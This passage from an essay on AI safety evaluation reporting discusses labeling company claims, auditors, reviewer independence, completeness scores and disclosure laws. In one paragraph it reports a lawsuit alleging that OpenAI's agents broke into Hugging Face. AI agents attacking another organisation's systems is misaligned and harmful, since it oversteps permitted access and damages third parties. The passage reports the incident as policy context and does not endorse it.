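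By January, readers should be able to verify the promise that each company has an outside auditor. Having an auditor won't change the label on the sample claim, which would rest on attestation only if an auditor examined the biological evidence and published a finding in its own name. An auditor hired to check whether a company has a safety team and follows its procedures might never look at that evidence.

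Courts can obtain evidence that the public can't. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to produce internal documents about its safeguards, such as the reports that the public has seen only in summary. Outsiders might then learn what evidence the company had when it declared its safeguards sufficient.

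### Objections to labeling

A company that has to label its own claims can choose the most convenient label. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect some authors to exaggerate how sensitive their evidence is so that they don't have to publish it. They would let reviewers challenge the choice of tier and let conferences reject papers whose authors acted in bad faith. Any paper reporting a test of whether a model can help with weapons would need an inventory, whatever the test found, so authors couldn't avoid the inventory by never mentioning a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking specific questions. For example, they ask about the question writers' expertise in the subject instead of asking in general how the test was developed.

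These defenses work best when a reviewer can reject a document. No reviewer can reject a system card, so a company could add "in our judgment" to every sentence. That would be an improvement in that the company would no longer be presenting declarations as measurements, but readers would probably stop noticing the phrase, as shoppers do with the notice on dietary supplements. Requiring the company to say whose judgment it was and what evidence they had would make the phrase harder to add without thinking.

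The reviewers may not be independent either. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, but in such a small field, that could rule out many of the people who understand the tests. Their main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, but an appendix also admits people from evaluation groups such as METR.

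A second objection is that readers may mistake a complete report for a good test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company could meet their own standard with badly flawed evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues describe their completeness score as measuring "adequacy not rigor". The danger is greatest for people who see only the total. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, so they could easily mistake a figure such as "26 out of 28" for a safety rating.

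The best reply is that outsiders can't find the flaws in a test they know nothing about. Reed and colleagues could explain why o3 and o1 had the same virology score because OpenAI had stated which version of the test it used. Publishing the list of missing items without a total would keep this benefit and make the score harder to misuse.

Checkable claims could also crowd out important ones. STREAM covers benchmarks but not trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help, even though Anthropic gave such a trial more weight than the benchmarks when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. If companies got credit only for well-documented benchmarks, they might run more benchmarks and fewer trials. Right-scaling could have a similar effect because the most dangerous tests are the hardest to show to anyone.

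McCaslin and colleagues partly address this by asking companies to explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to the conclusion, including evidence from outside the benchmarks. In one of their model answers, a company says that some of its important evidence comes from tests it can't describe. A reporting format can't make a company discuss a danger it would rather leave out, but a law can set questions that every company has to answer. SB 53 does this to some extent by requiring assessments of catastrophic risk. However, the threat of penalties tends to reduce what companies disclose, because a lawyer who worries about misleading statements will often advise a company to say less.

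The companies' most likely objection is that criticism falls on those that disclose the most. Reed and colleagues chose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because their reports were among the most detailed. Some other companies had released leading models with no report, or with too little about biological tests to compare. The study therefore listed the omissions of these three companies one by one and didn't score the others.

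STREAM's half points are meant to give companies credit for honest but incomplete efforts, which slightly reduces the penalty for openness. The penalty would fall further if comparisons included companies that disclose nothing and scored them zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly argue that when a company refuses even confidential review, the refusal is information about its claim. Laws that apply to every large developer should also reduce the penalty, but only if the required minimum is specific. If a one-line verdict is enough to comply, a company that publishes its test results, its reasoning and its staff's disagreements will still give critics far more material than a rival that publishes one sentence.
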